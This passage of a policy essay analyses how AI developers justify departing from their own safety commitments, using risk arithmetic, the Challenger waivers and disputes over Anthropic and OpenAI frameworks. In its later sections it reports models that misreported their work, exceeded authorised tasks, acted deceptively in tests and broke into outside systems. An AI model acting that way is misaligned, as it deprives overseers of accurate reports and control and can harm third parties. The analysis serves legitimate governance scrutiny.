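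Uncertainty about rivals has opposite effects under the two companies' rules. OpenAI can use its clause only after confirming that a rival lacks comparable safeguards, so it must keep its own in place if it cannot tell. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only when it has evidence of its own lead or of its rivals' safety, so without that evidence it may proceed. Anthropic expects that it will often lack this information and have to use its best judgement.

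### The argument in four premises

The full argument for going ahead has four premises:

1. Rivals will release comparable models without the safeguard, whatever this developer does.
2. Given those releases, the developer's own departure adds little risk.
3. By staying at the frontier, among the makers of the most capable models, the developer does enough good to outweigh that addition.
4. No less harmful course would achieve the same good.

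Events in 2026 suggest that rivals are less certain to go ahead than the argument assumes. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the development of the most advanced models, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk signalled support, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. It says this weakened its competitive position and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, although it said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it was preparing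 for, where one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

A developer can reply that temporary pauses at two American companies do not bind anyone else. The Indian Express also reports resistance to a slowdown from President Trump and from Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia. If one reckless release is enough to equip every attacker, restraint by four other developers will not help. This is a fair reply, but a developer who makes it has to identify the rival and the model, and explain why its own restraint would not influence that rival, rather than just point to competition in general.

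A developer that claims its departure would add little risk has to show that the rival's model is as capable, and its safeguards as weak, as the developer believes. It also has to show that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues find serious difficulties with each step. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in 2025, it was still trying to determine whether its own model had definitely crossed the relevant threshold. A developer will usually know even less about a rival's model. The rival's published results may come from different tests or overstate the model's performance, and the rival may keep some safeguards secret.

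Even with perfect information, the answer depends on the kind of harm. An attacker gains nothing from a second unguarded model only if he already knows about the first, can easily switch to it, and would find the two together no more useful than either alone. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely, because different models can have complementary strengths.

Accidents can happen without an attacker. Suppose a rival with 10 million users has no safeguard against dangerous medical advice, and a developer with 500 million users removes its own safeguard because the rival has none. The number of people exposed rises from 10 million to as many as 510 million. The developer cannot call its contribution small just because the rival's model gives equally bad advice.

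The argument is much stronger for misuse if the rival's model is well known, at least as capable as the developer's, free to download and without working safeguards. An attacker who has that model gains little from the developer's, and the developer can test the rival's model directly instead of relying on the rival's reports.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research and the least careful set the pace. But a developer that discounts the harm it causes because rivals would cause it anyway must discount its benefits in the same way. If five developers all do safety research and one leaves, the world loses only the discoveries that the other four would not have made. And if a rival's model is similar enough for attackers to switch to it easily, hospitals may be able to switch too.

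The developer may answer that its rivals' safety research is no substitute for its own. It may study failures that they ignore, or publish methods that they would keep secret. Outsiders can check some of this by reading its publications. But this reply works best for an unusually careful developer, and each time the developer drops a safeguard to keep up with rivals, it weakens its claim to be unusually careful.

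**Is there a less harmful course?** Staying at the frontier rarely depends on one release, so a developer can wait a few weeks or give access only to vetted customers. Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20 percent more computing. By September 1, OpenAI was preparing to release Astra with stronger safeguards, so precautions on that scale evidently did not force it out of the competition.

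A safeguard that takes a year to build could delay a model's release, which could be dangerous if people urgently need the model for protection, as in the emergency that Anthropic described in 2023. If attackers are using a rival's unguarded model to break into power companies, those companies may need an equally capable model to find their own weaknesses first. This is a good reason to give defenders access quickly, but it does not justify removing a filter for everyone else.

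A developer could also try to change the conditions that make keeping the safeguard a disadvantage. InfoCom reports that in December 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would require companies to show adequate safeguards before their models crossed a set capability limit. OpenAI argued that such standards would spare more cautious companies a competitive disadvantage. A developer that uses the marginal-risk argument without having sought anything similar has not shown that it had no better option. Anthropic must report its advocacy, which gives a reviewer some evidence of whether it has tried.

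### What five small risks add up to

Suppose five developers each release a model without an important safeguard, and each release has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster after *n* releases is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Unguarded releases | Total chance of disaster | Added by the latest release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00 points |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.99 points |
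| 3 | 2.97% | 0.98 points |
| 4 | 3.94% | 0.97 points |
| 5 | 4.90% | 0.96 points |

The fifth developer can say that it added less than one percentage point to an existing risk. Each of the others can make a similar claim about its own release, but together they have created a risk of almost one in twenty.

The rivals' releases barely change the risk the fifth developer adds. Its model would have added 1.00 percentage points on its own, and it adds 0.96 after the other four. If the developer considers that acceptable, it is because 1 percent seems low, which it would have done without rivals too. Whether it is low depends on how bad the disaster would be. For a loss of $200 billion, which falls within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, an additional 0.96 points adds about $1.9 billion in expected losses.

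The total risk also grows as developers release new models. If each of the five made two such releases a year, each adding a new 1 percent risk, the chance of a disaster would be 9.6 percent after one year and 26 percent after three. Williams and colleagues call this gradual accumulation a "boiling frog" effect. Each developer treats the existing risk as its starting point and asks only whether its own addition is tolerable.

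The result is different if the five models all create the same danger. Suppose an attacker needs one unguarded model and any of the five will do. The first release raises the chance of disaster from zero to 1 percent, and the other four add nothing. The later developers can then correctly say that their releases make no difference. The first developer cannot say this, because attackers had no unguarded model before its release.

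Many real dangers probably fall between these extremes. If half of each model's risk is common to all five and the other half is specific to that model, the first release adds about 1 point and the fifth about 0.5. A reviewer judging a marginal-risk argument therefore needs to know how much the dangers overlap, and a developer can't establish that just by showing that rivals have similar models.

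Where the overlap is complete, even the first developer can argue that withdrawing its model would change nothing once a second unguarded model is available. Eventually all five developers can truthfully say this, although the danger would end if they all withdrew their models. None of the five models would reach Meta's critical level, because the disaster could still occur if any one of them were missing.

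Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who breathed asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two was enough to make him ill. Each mining company could argue that he would have become ill even if it had protected him. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

### When each developer cites the others

So far this section has taken rivals' releases as given, but developers may be responding to one another. Suppose developer A expects developer B to release a model without a filter next month, so A removes its own filter. B expects the same of A and does likewise. Both predictions come true, and each company can point to the other's unfiltered model as evidence that it was right. If each had expected the other to keep its filter, both might have kept theirs. Similarly, in Obstfeld's model of exchange rates, the expectation of a devaluation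 can help to cause it.

OpenAI's clause prevents this version of the problem because it applies only if a rival has already acted. Anthropic's 2024 clause did not prevent it, because it also covered a rival that was about to pass a threshold.

A mistake can start the same process even without predictions. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, and developers A, B and C all score 80 and follow OpenAI's clause. A wrongly concludes that B has fallen to 60, so it lowers its own safeguards to 65, which it believes is still more protective than B. B can then correctly point to A's 65 and go down to 66, and C can do the same. The decline stops there because each developer must stay above the one it cites, but one honest error has lowered each developer's score by about 14 points. If a careless newcomer then enters at 40, all three may go down to 41.

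Advance notice could prevent the error from spreading. If A had to announce the change and wait two weeks before making it, B could show that its safeguards were still at 80. OpenAI promises an announcement but no waiting period.

A developer can avoid the circularity by using a baseline that its rivals cannot change. OpenAI already does this when it measures capability in biology and chemistry. Whether a model reaches High depends on how much more it helps a novice than the tools available in 2021 did. If OpenAI also judged its safeguards against a fixed baseline, a rival's carelessness would give it no reason to weaken them.

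The disadvantage is that OpenAI would sometimes keep a safeguard that had become useless because attackers could freely download an equivalent model. Keeping a filter on weapons advice would cause some delay and make the model refuse some harmless questions. A safeguard that takes a year to build could be a much greater burden, and the developer might have a case for an exception. It would need to identify the release that made the safeguard useless and show that the rival had not released that model in response to the developer's plans.

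## Why a developer's own certification is weak evidence

A developer that certifies its own exception does not have to convince anyone else that its rivals lack a safeguard or that its emergency is real. When it announces that the exception is justified, how much an outsider should believe it depends mostly on how often it would have said the same about an unjustified exception.

### What the announcement is worth

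In a hypothetical example, developers propose 1,000 exceptions, of which 300 are justified. They certify 95 percent of the justified ones (285) and 60 percent of the other 700 (420). Of the 705 certified exceptions, about 40 percent are justified, compared with 30 percent of all those proposed. Certification therefore gives an outsider some evidence that an exception is justified, but a certified exception is still more likely to be unjustified than justified.

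In general, if *p* is the share of proposals that are justified, *a* the share of justified ones that the developer certifies, and *b* the share of unjustified ones that it certifies, then the chance that a certified exception is justified is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose outside review cuts *b*, the share of unjustified exceptions that are approved, from 60 to 20 percent. Then 140 unjustified exceptions get through along with 285 justified ones, so about 67 percent of the 425 approved exceptions are justified. Raising *a*, the share of justified exceptions that are approved, hardly helps. If a developer approved every justified exception but still approved 60 percent of the unjustified ones, only 42 percent of its approved exceptions would be justified.

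A developer's refusal to certify a proposal is much more informative than its certification, which an outsider has little reason to trust. In the original example, the developers decline to certify 295 proposals, of which only 15 are justified, so an outsider can be about 95 percent confident that a refusal is correct.

This result assumes that only 30 percent of proposals are justified. If 80 percent were, then 86 percent of the certified ones would be too, and many people would accept that. Nobody has measured the real figures. Staff have less reason to hold back a weak request when approval is easy, so a high *b* will probably lower *p* as well. A developer's claim that its staff only ask for an exception when they have a good reason is therefore more plausible where exceptions are hard to get.

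### Money and competition

A developer earns money as soon as it releases a model and loses customers to rivals if it waits. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that these incentives are enough to weaken commitments without anyone being negligent, because the companies both write the rules and judge whether they have kept them. She cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. On this view, even a company that starts out concerned about safety has to act like any other business to stay at the frontier.

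Gallagher writes from the perspective of The Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' breaches of their safety policies, so one would expect her to take this view. Her strongest evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy and later led the work on the February 2026 version that dropped most of its required safeguards. Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept going. Karnofsky wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

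Karnofsky was defending the decision to drop those rules, so he had a reason to stress their drawbacks. But he was also admitting something awkward about his own employer, and the mechanism he describes is plausible. The more a company stands to lose from a finding, the less an outsider learns when it reports finding nothing. This applies both to exceptions and to the earlier question of whether a commitment covers the model at all, because a developer that finds its model below the threshold doesn't need an exception.

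Karnofsky's remedy was to make less depend on the finding. He expects Anthropic to find it easier to be honest about risk if an unwelcome conclusion does not oblige it to stop. That may well be right, but the obligation to stop was much of the reason for having the threshold. Another remedy is to keep that obligation and have someone who loses nothing by it make the finding. Such a reviewer can make the findings more accurate but does not improve a bad rule, so this would not answer Karnofsky's other objection, that it was unreasonable to ask one company to pause alone.

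### Self-serving judgement in sincere people

People whose interests are at stake can also misjudge a case without knowing it. The psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis asked participants how much a worker should get for ten hours' work when another had earned $25 for seven hours at the same task. The average answer was $30.29 among participants who imagined being the seven-hour worker and $35.24 among those who imagined being the ten-hour worker.

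Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments that show where the bias comes from. Students were randomly assigned to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a traffic accident, and both sides read the same file. They then predicted what a judge would award and tried to reach a settlement. Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants did, even though accurate predictions earned a small bonus. In one version, some pairs learned their roles before they read the file and others only afterwards. Of the pairs who learned their roles first, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of the others.

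The bias therefore seems to arise largely during reading, when people who already know which answer they need give more weight to the facts that support it. The same review includes a field study of teachers' unions and school boards negotiating real salaries in Pennsylvania. Each side named the districts it considered comparable, and the districts the unions named paid higher salaries. A developer that chooses which rivals' safeguards to compare with its own could be biased in the same way.

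The subjects of these experiments were students and wage negotiators, and nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on safety officers, who may have more practice at weighing evidence against their own side. Babcock and Loewenstein report that the bias can be reduced, for example by having people list the weaknesses of their own case. A developer could require such a list in every request for an exception. But it can't reproduce the condition that worked best in the lawsuit experiment, because its staff know who employs them before they open the file. An outside reviewer can come closer to that condition, although one who depends on the developer's fees may also be biased.

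### Control over the evidence

Even an unbiased reader of the developer's announcement sees only the results the developer chose to publish, from tests it chose to run. Gallagher gives the example of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Google's Gemini 3 model, which Google updated in February 2026. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson answered that the existing evaluations of the earlier model applied. Google later added that it had carried out additional safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

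That may be true, but an outsider who has only this answer doesn't know what the tests measured, how hard the testers tried, or what result would have made Google hold the model back. The spokesperson would have given the same answer whether the evaluation was thorough or perfunctory.

### The Challenger waivers

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch and its crew of seven died. A seal in one of its two booster rockets had failed. Later that year, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA managers had known for years that hot gas was damaging these seals and had repeatedly decided to keep flying.

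The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster from steel segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one. A year later NASA accepted that the backup might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure. NASA's rules required a backup for parts like this, so managers signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. One of the managers involved, Glynn Lunney, told the Commission he had assumed the backup would work most of the time, though he knew of no experience that showed it.

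After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn at most 0.090 inches into a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with a 0.095-inch cut still sealed. Managers took this narrow margin as a reason to fly. The Commission's record of the flight reviews shows that by September they were using the concept of "allowable" erosion at the highest level of review before a launch.

On a flight in April 1985, gas burned 0.171 inches into the first sealing ring in a booster joint, nearly twice the calculated maximum. That ring had never sealed, and the gas had damaged the backup as well. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under NASA's definition, this barred a launch until engineers had fixed the problem or there was sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy had the authority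 to waive the constraint, and he waived it for six flights in a row.

Mulloy testified that, to him, dealing with the constraint meant checking at each flight review whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". Every damaged ring that came back from a safe flight added to that base, so similar or slightly worse damage looked familiar the next time. Each safe landing seemed to confirm the last waiver and became a reason to grant the next one.

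In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report, the physicist Richard Feynman criticizes officials for claiming a "safety factor of three" because gas had burned only a third as deep as needed to make a ring fail. He compares this to a new bridge where a crack appears a third of the way through a beam under the expected load. The design did not allow for any crack, so the crack shows that the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

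The safe flights were also much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Feynman reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Six flights in a row would all return safely 94 percent of the time if the engineers were right, and almost 100 percent of the time if the managers were. Six safe landings therefore gave hardly any reason to prefer one estimate to the other. A developer that skips a test before six releases and sees no disaster has learned just as little, and perhaps less, because a shuttle accident is obvious at once, while the harm from a model could take months to appear.

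The evidence also lost detail as it moved up the hierarchy. In February 1985, an 18-page briefing included a warning that cold weather made leaks more likely. Staff cut it to one page for the highest level of review, and that page did not mention temperature. On the night before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, managers looked at the temperatures of only the flights with damaged seals and saw no pattern. Challenger's seals were at 31 degrees Fahrenheit when it took off. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above.

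The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching, and its managers overruled them after NASA objected. The Commission concluded that the managers did this to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the senior officials responsible for the launch had never heard of the constraint or the six waivers. Five days before the launch, staff had marked the seal problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error. That left nothing on file to alert the officials, and Challenger flew without even a recorded waiver.

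The case fits less neatly because Mulloy's constraint concerned the joint at the rocket's nozzle, while the seal that failed was in a joint between two segments, for which he had imposed no constraint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that such a large error in the calculation for one joint should have made him doubt the calculation for the other. Still, the constraint applied to the whole flight. If NASA had enforced it, Challenger would have stayed on the ground until someone fixed the nozzle joint or found a much better argument for flying.

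The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who later studied the decision, disagrees with the Commission about the kind of failure it was. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that she had expected to find rule violations but found actions "completely in accordance with NASA rules". She also rejects Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the engineers' repairs seemed to work and the shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

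If her account is right, the managers deserve less blame, but the case for self-certification is weaker. NASA could have replaced reckless managers with more careful people. But if careful people reached the same result by following the procedure, a compliance review of the waivers might have found little to object to, apart from the failure to report the constraint to senior officials. A merits reviewer would have had to ask why unexpected damage counted as a reason for confidence.

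### When several developers can each act alone

The risk of error grows when one organisation makes the same kind of decision many times, as NASA did, and also when several organisations each make a decision once. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses the second case. In one of its examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon anyone can find out how it was done.

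When several developers can each act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic of them. Suppose that five developers are each considering a harmful step, such as releasing a model without a particular safeguard, and that each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five decline is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, which leaves a 67 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. To bring that chance down to 20 percent, each developer would have to cut its error rate to about 4.4 percent.

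Developers' errors are not fully independent, since they use similar tests and read the same research. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance would be 20 percent again, so the true figure is probably between that and the figure for independent errors. The curse matters only where one release is enough to do the damage, for example by equipping every attacker.

A developer that knows about the unilateralist's curse can partly correct for it. If four others with much the same evidence have declined to take a step, the fifth should suspect that it is mistaken. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. But developers don't always know what the others have considered and rejected, and a rival may have declined for commercial reasons rather than safety reasons.

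A shared reviewer helps even if it judges no better than the developers. Suppose all five need approval from the same outside body, which also wrongly approves harmful steps 20 percent of the time and gives every applicant the same answer. The chance that the harmful step goes ahead then falls from 67 percent to about 13 percent.

### The case for trusting the developer

Developers know their models far better than outsiders do. An outside reviewer may misunderstand a test, demand a safeguard that makes no difference, or reject a justified exception. In the invented example, with 300 justified and 700 unjustified requests, suppose that review cuts approvals from 95 to 80 percent for justified exceptions and from 60 to 20 percent for unjustified ones. It then blocks 280 more unjustified exceptions, but also 45 more justified ones. That seems worthwhile unless the 45 include urgent repairs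 to models that are already doing harm.

Insiders do know more than outsiders, but the people who know the most are often not the ones who sign the certification. At Thiokol, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president in July 1985 that the seals could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". An outside reviewer with the right to talk to Boisjoly could have learned of the problem from him. Insiders' knowledge is therefore a better reason for a reviewer to question the engineers than to accept a certificate from their managers.

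A developer also has its reputation to protect. If it certifies a bad exception and people are hurt, it may lose customers and staff and face new laws. This threat should deter it from taking risks it recognises, but it is much less of a deterrent when the developer has sincerely misjudged the risk. NASA's managers had a great deal to lose, and they went ahead because they believed the seals would hold.

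The best evidence in developers' favour is that they sometimes do hold a model back. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, and that in some of them it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports an improvement, that the model was less inclined to give up when a task became hard. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done.

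The decision was probably expensive, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that it came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Outsiders can take this refusal seriously because a company has little reason to invent a safety problem in its own product. The refusal also shows that OpenAI's internal checks can stop a finished model, which would be impossible if *b* were 100 percent.

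It is harder to say how far below 100 percent *b* is. The Free Press Journal describes the case as rare. It also came after a summer in which OpenAI's models had broken into outside systems. Another incident would have been unusually damaging then, and the company might have decided differently in a quieter year. OpenAI was also applying its ordinary release standard and had not declared an exception justified. To estimate *b*, an outsider would need to know how many models or exceptions OpenAI should have stopped but didn't, and they can't learn that from one refusal.

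## Departures that are never declared as exceptions

A developer that amends or reinterprets its rule issues no certificate for an outsider to discount, because by its own account it has made no exception. That was the position of Anthropic or OpenAI in each of four disputes between May 2025 and September 2026, so a reviewer who acted only on declared exceptions would have examined none of them.

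### A footnote about insiders

Until February 2026, Anthropic grouped its required safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, included a security standard meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters. The standard listed the kinds of thief Anthropic did not have to be able to stop. Until May 14, 2025, the only employees on that list were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which roughly means skilled staff working for a foreign government. That day, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the list covered all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

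Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, eight days after it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Its policy at the time required ASL-3 safeguards for a model unless Anthropic could show that the model was still well short of the relevant capability threshold. Anthropic could no longer show this for biological and chemical weapons, so Opus 4 became the first model it released under ASL-3.

Anthropic explains the change in its policy's changelog. The danger from weapons advice arises when many people can use an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats the filters) was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought theft by employees added little to the risk. ASL-3 also applied to models that could automate AI research, but with those models Anthropic feared sabotage of its work by the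 model itself, which better protection against theft would not prevent.

 

Anthropic's argument about research is persuasive, but its argument about weapons is incomplete. An employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give every user an unguarded model, which is the outcome Anthropic says it fears. The small number of employees who could do this makes the harm less likely but does not reduce its size.

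The timing invites the criticism that Anthropic weakened the standard because it was about to miss it. Both of its arguments were already available on March 31, when it published the previous version of the policy, and the obvious difference six weeks later was that Opus 4 was nearly ready. A more innocent explanation is that people often find out what a standard means only when they have to apply it. Holden Karnofsky has since written that staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought that even technical employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, while others thought such insiders were out of scope. He considers the stricter goal unrealistic in the time the company had, and thinks the company probably meets the looser one.

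If he is right, Anthropic resolved a real ambiguity by choosing the reading it could satisfy. Its website lists the change as "a minor revision" and links to a marked-up copy (Anthropic, 2026). The company published the new text on time, so a compliance reviewer would have had nothing to report.

### OpenAI's reading of its own table

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. For models at that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company's own staff use the model on a large scale. Misalignment means that a model deceives its developers, sabotages their research or otherwise works against their intentions.

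The safeguards column attaches no further condition to this, but the harm column does, because it describes models escaping OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, such as those needed for a cyberattack.

In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had recently realised its requirement for misalignment safeguards was ambiguously worded. It said it had meant the requirement to apply only to models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence this model had that autonomy. It promised to clarify the wording in a future version.

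The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The group said this broke California's new law, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks. As Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the text ambiguous. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and said its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed that the model did not show long-range autonomy. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

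OpenAI's reading has some merit, because the safeguards in each row are meant to prevent the harms in that row, and misalignment safeguards would prevent only the harm that depends on autonomy. But anyone who wants to know what OpenAI must do will look in the requirements column. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from before the dispute, lists misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability, but adds "probably". So the critics' reading was the natural one, but it was possible to doubt it before anyone had a stake in the answer.

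OpenAI's factual claim is less well supported than its argument about the wording. OpenAI admits in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model and observed it still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This does not establish that the model could work undirected for that long, but it is a reason to want better tests.

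OpenAI also handled its uncertainty about the model's cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, it took the lack of evidence as a reason to leave the misalignment safeguards off. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, those safeguards would have applied on either reading.

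OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. On the critics' reading, large-scale internal use of the model was therefore a breach.

The argument returned in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said in an interview that those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The incident meant that OpenAI could no longer rely on the same reading for its newer models, but it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy in February, because it involved later models.

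By then there was also a dispute about whether the models had reached Critical, which would have obliged OpenAI to halt development. Johnston thought a plain reading suggested they had. He conceded that one route to Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this and said it was conducting a review.

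### Risk tiers missing from three releases

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI systems. For each risk, OpenAI is to give the model a tier from one to three, which determines the precautions.

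In September the Midas Project reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed these models, the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulations.

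That answer seems to assume that one assessment can serve for both, but the two cover different risks. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI could reply that it studies related abilities under that framework, such as undermining safeguards, but these are only research topics and have no High or Critical thresholds. The newer document also includes single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far less than the severe harm that the Preparedness Framework covers. So a model could fall below every threshold in the Preparedness Framework and still pose a risk that the newer document covers.

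OpenAI's statement does not make clear what happened inside the company. Staff may have assigned the tiers and kept them private, in which case the question is whether OpenAI had promised to publish them. They may have decided that a High or Critical rating could substitute for a tier, which would be a reinterpretation. Or they may have assigned no tiers, which would be a plain breach. A compliance reviewer with access to the files could find out quickly by asking for the tier assignments and their dates. The public doesn't have that access and has only one watchdog's accusation and the company's denial.

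### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0. This was a much larger change than the footnote, and Anthropic explained it at length. It had previously described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, it removed that language and turned many of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

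Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons in its announcement. First, tests had not shown clearly when a model crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

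Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, rejects the comparison with Ulysses at the mast, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving that impression. He always saw the first policy as a draft. He thinks people should judge each revision by whether it improves the policy, without presuming that a change is bad. He also argues that it was better to revise the policy early and on principle than at the last possible moment, when other companies would have learned that they can scrap a commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

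Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, began with a rather negative view and ended with a more favourable one. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return. They also note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation. But Anthropic kept its existing protections, and it now publishes its reasons for going ahead in Risk Reports, which they say no other leading developer does in a structured way.

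Their main argument for the change is that Anthropic's two alternatives were worse. It could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind, or kept the promise and used the old escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its added risk was small. They prefer dropping the promise openly because they think that is more honest than keeping a commitment the company won't follow.

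The escape clause had an advantage for outside reviewers, though, because Anthropic could have used it only by declaring an exception. Now Anthropic could go ahead without declaring one and would explain the decision in a Risk Report. Karnofsky's request that people judge revisions on their merits is reasonable, but the judge has to be someone other than the person who led the revision, and the policy doesn't call for outside review of amendments.

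The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was finding hard to apply. The old policy required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, identifying the main risks from a misaligned model and explaining how it had reduced them. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did not use the change to avoid the subject.

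### Rewording the threshold for automated research

In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced the old research thresholds with one that a model would reach if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic's promises about competitors and its duty to obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report depend on this definition.

In April, Anthropic reworded the threshold in version 3.1 of the policy to make clear that it meant a doubling in AI progress, not researchers' productivity. On its website, it said the update did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it also called the update mostly a clarification, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold, which it did not mention on the website.

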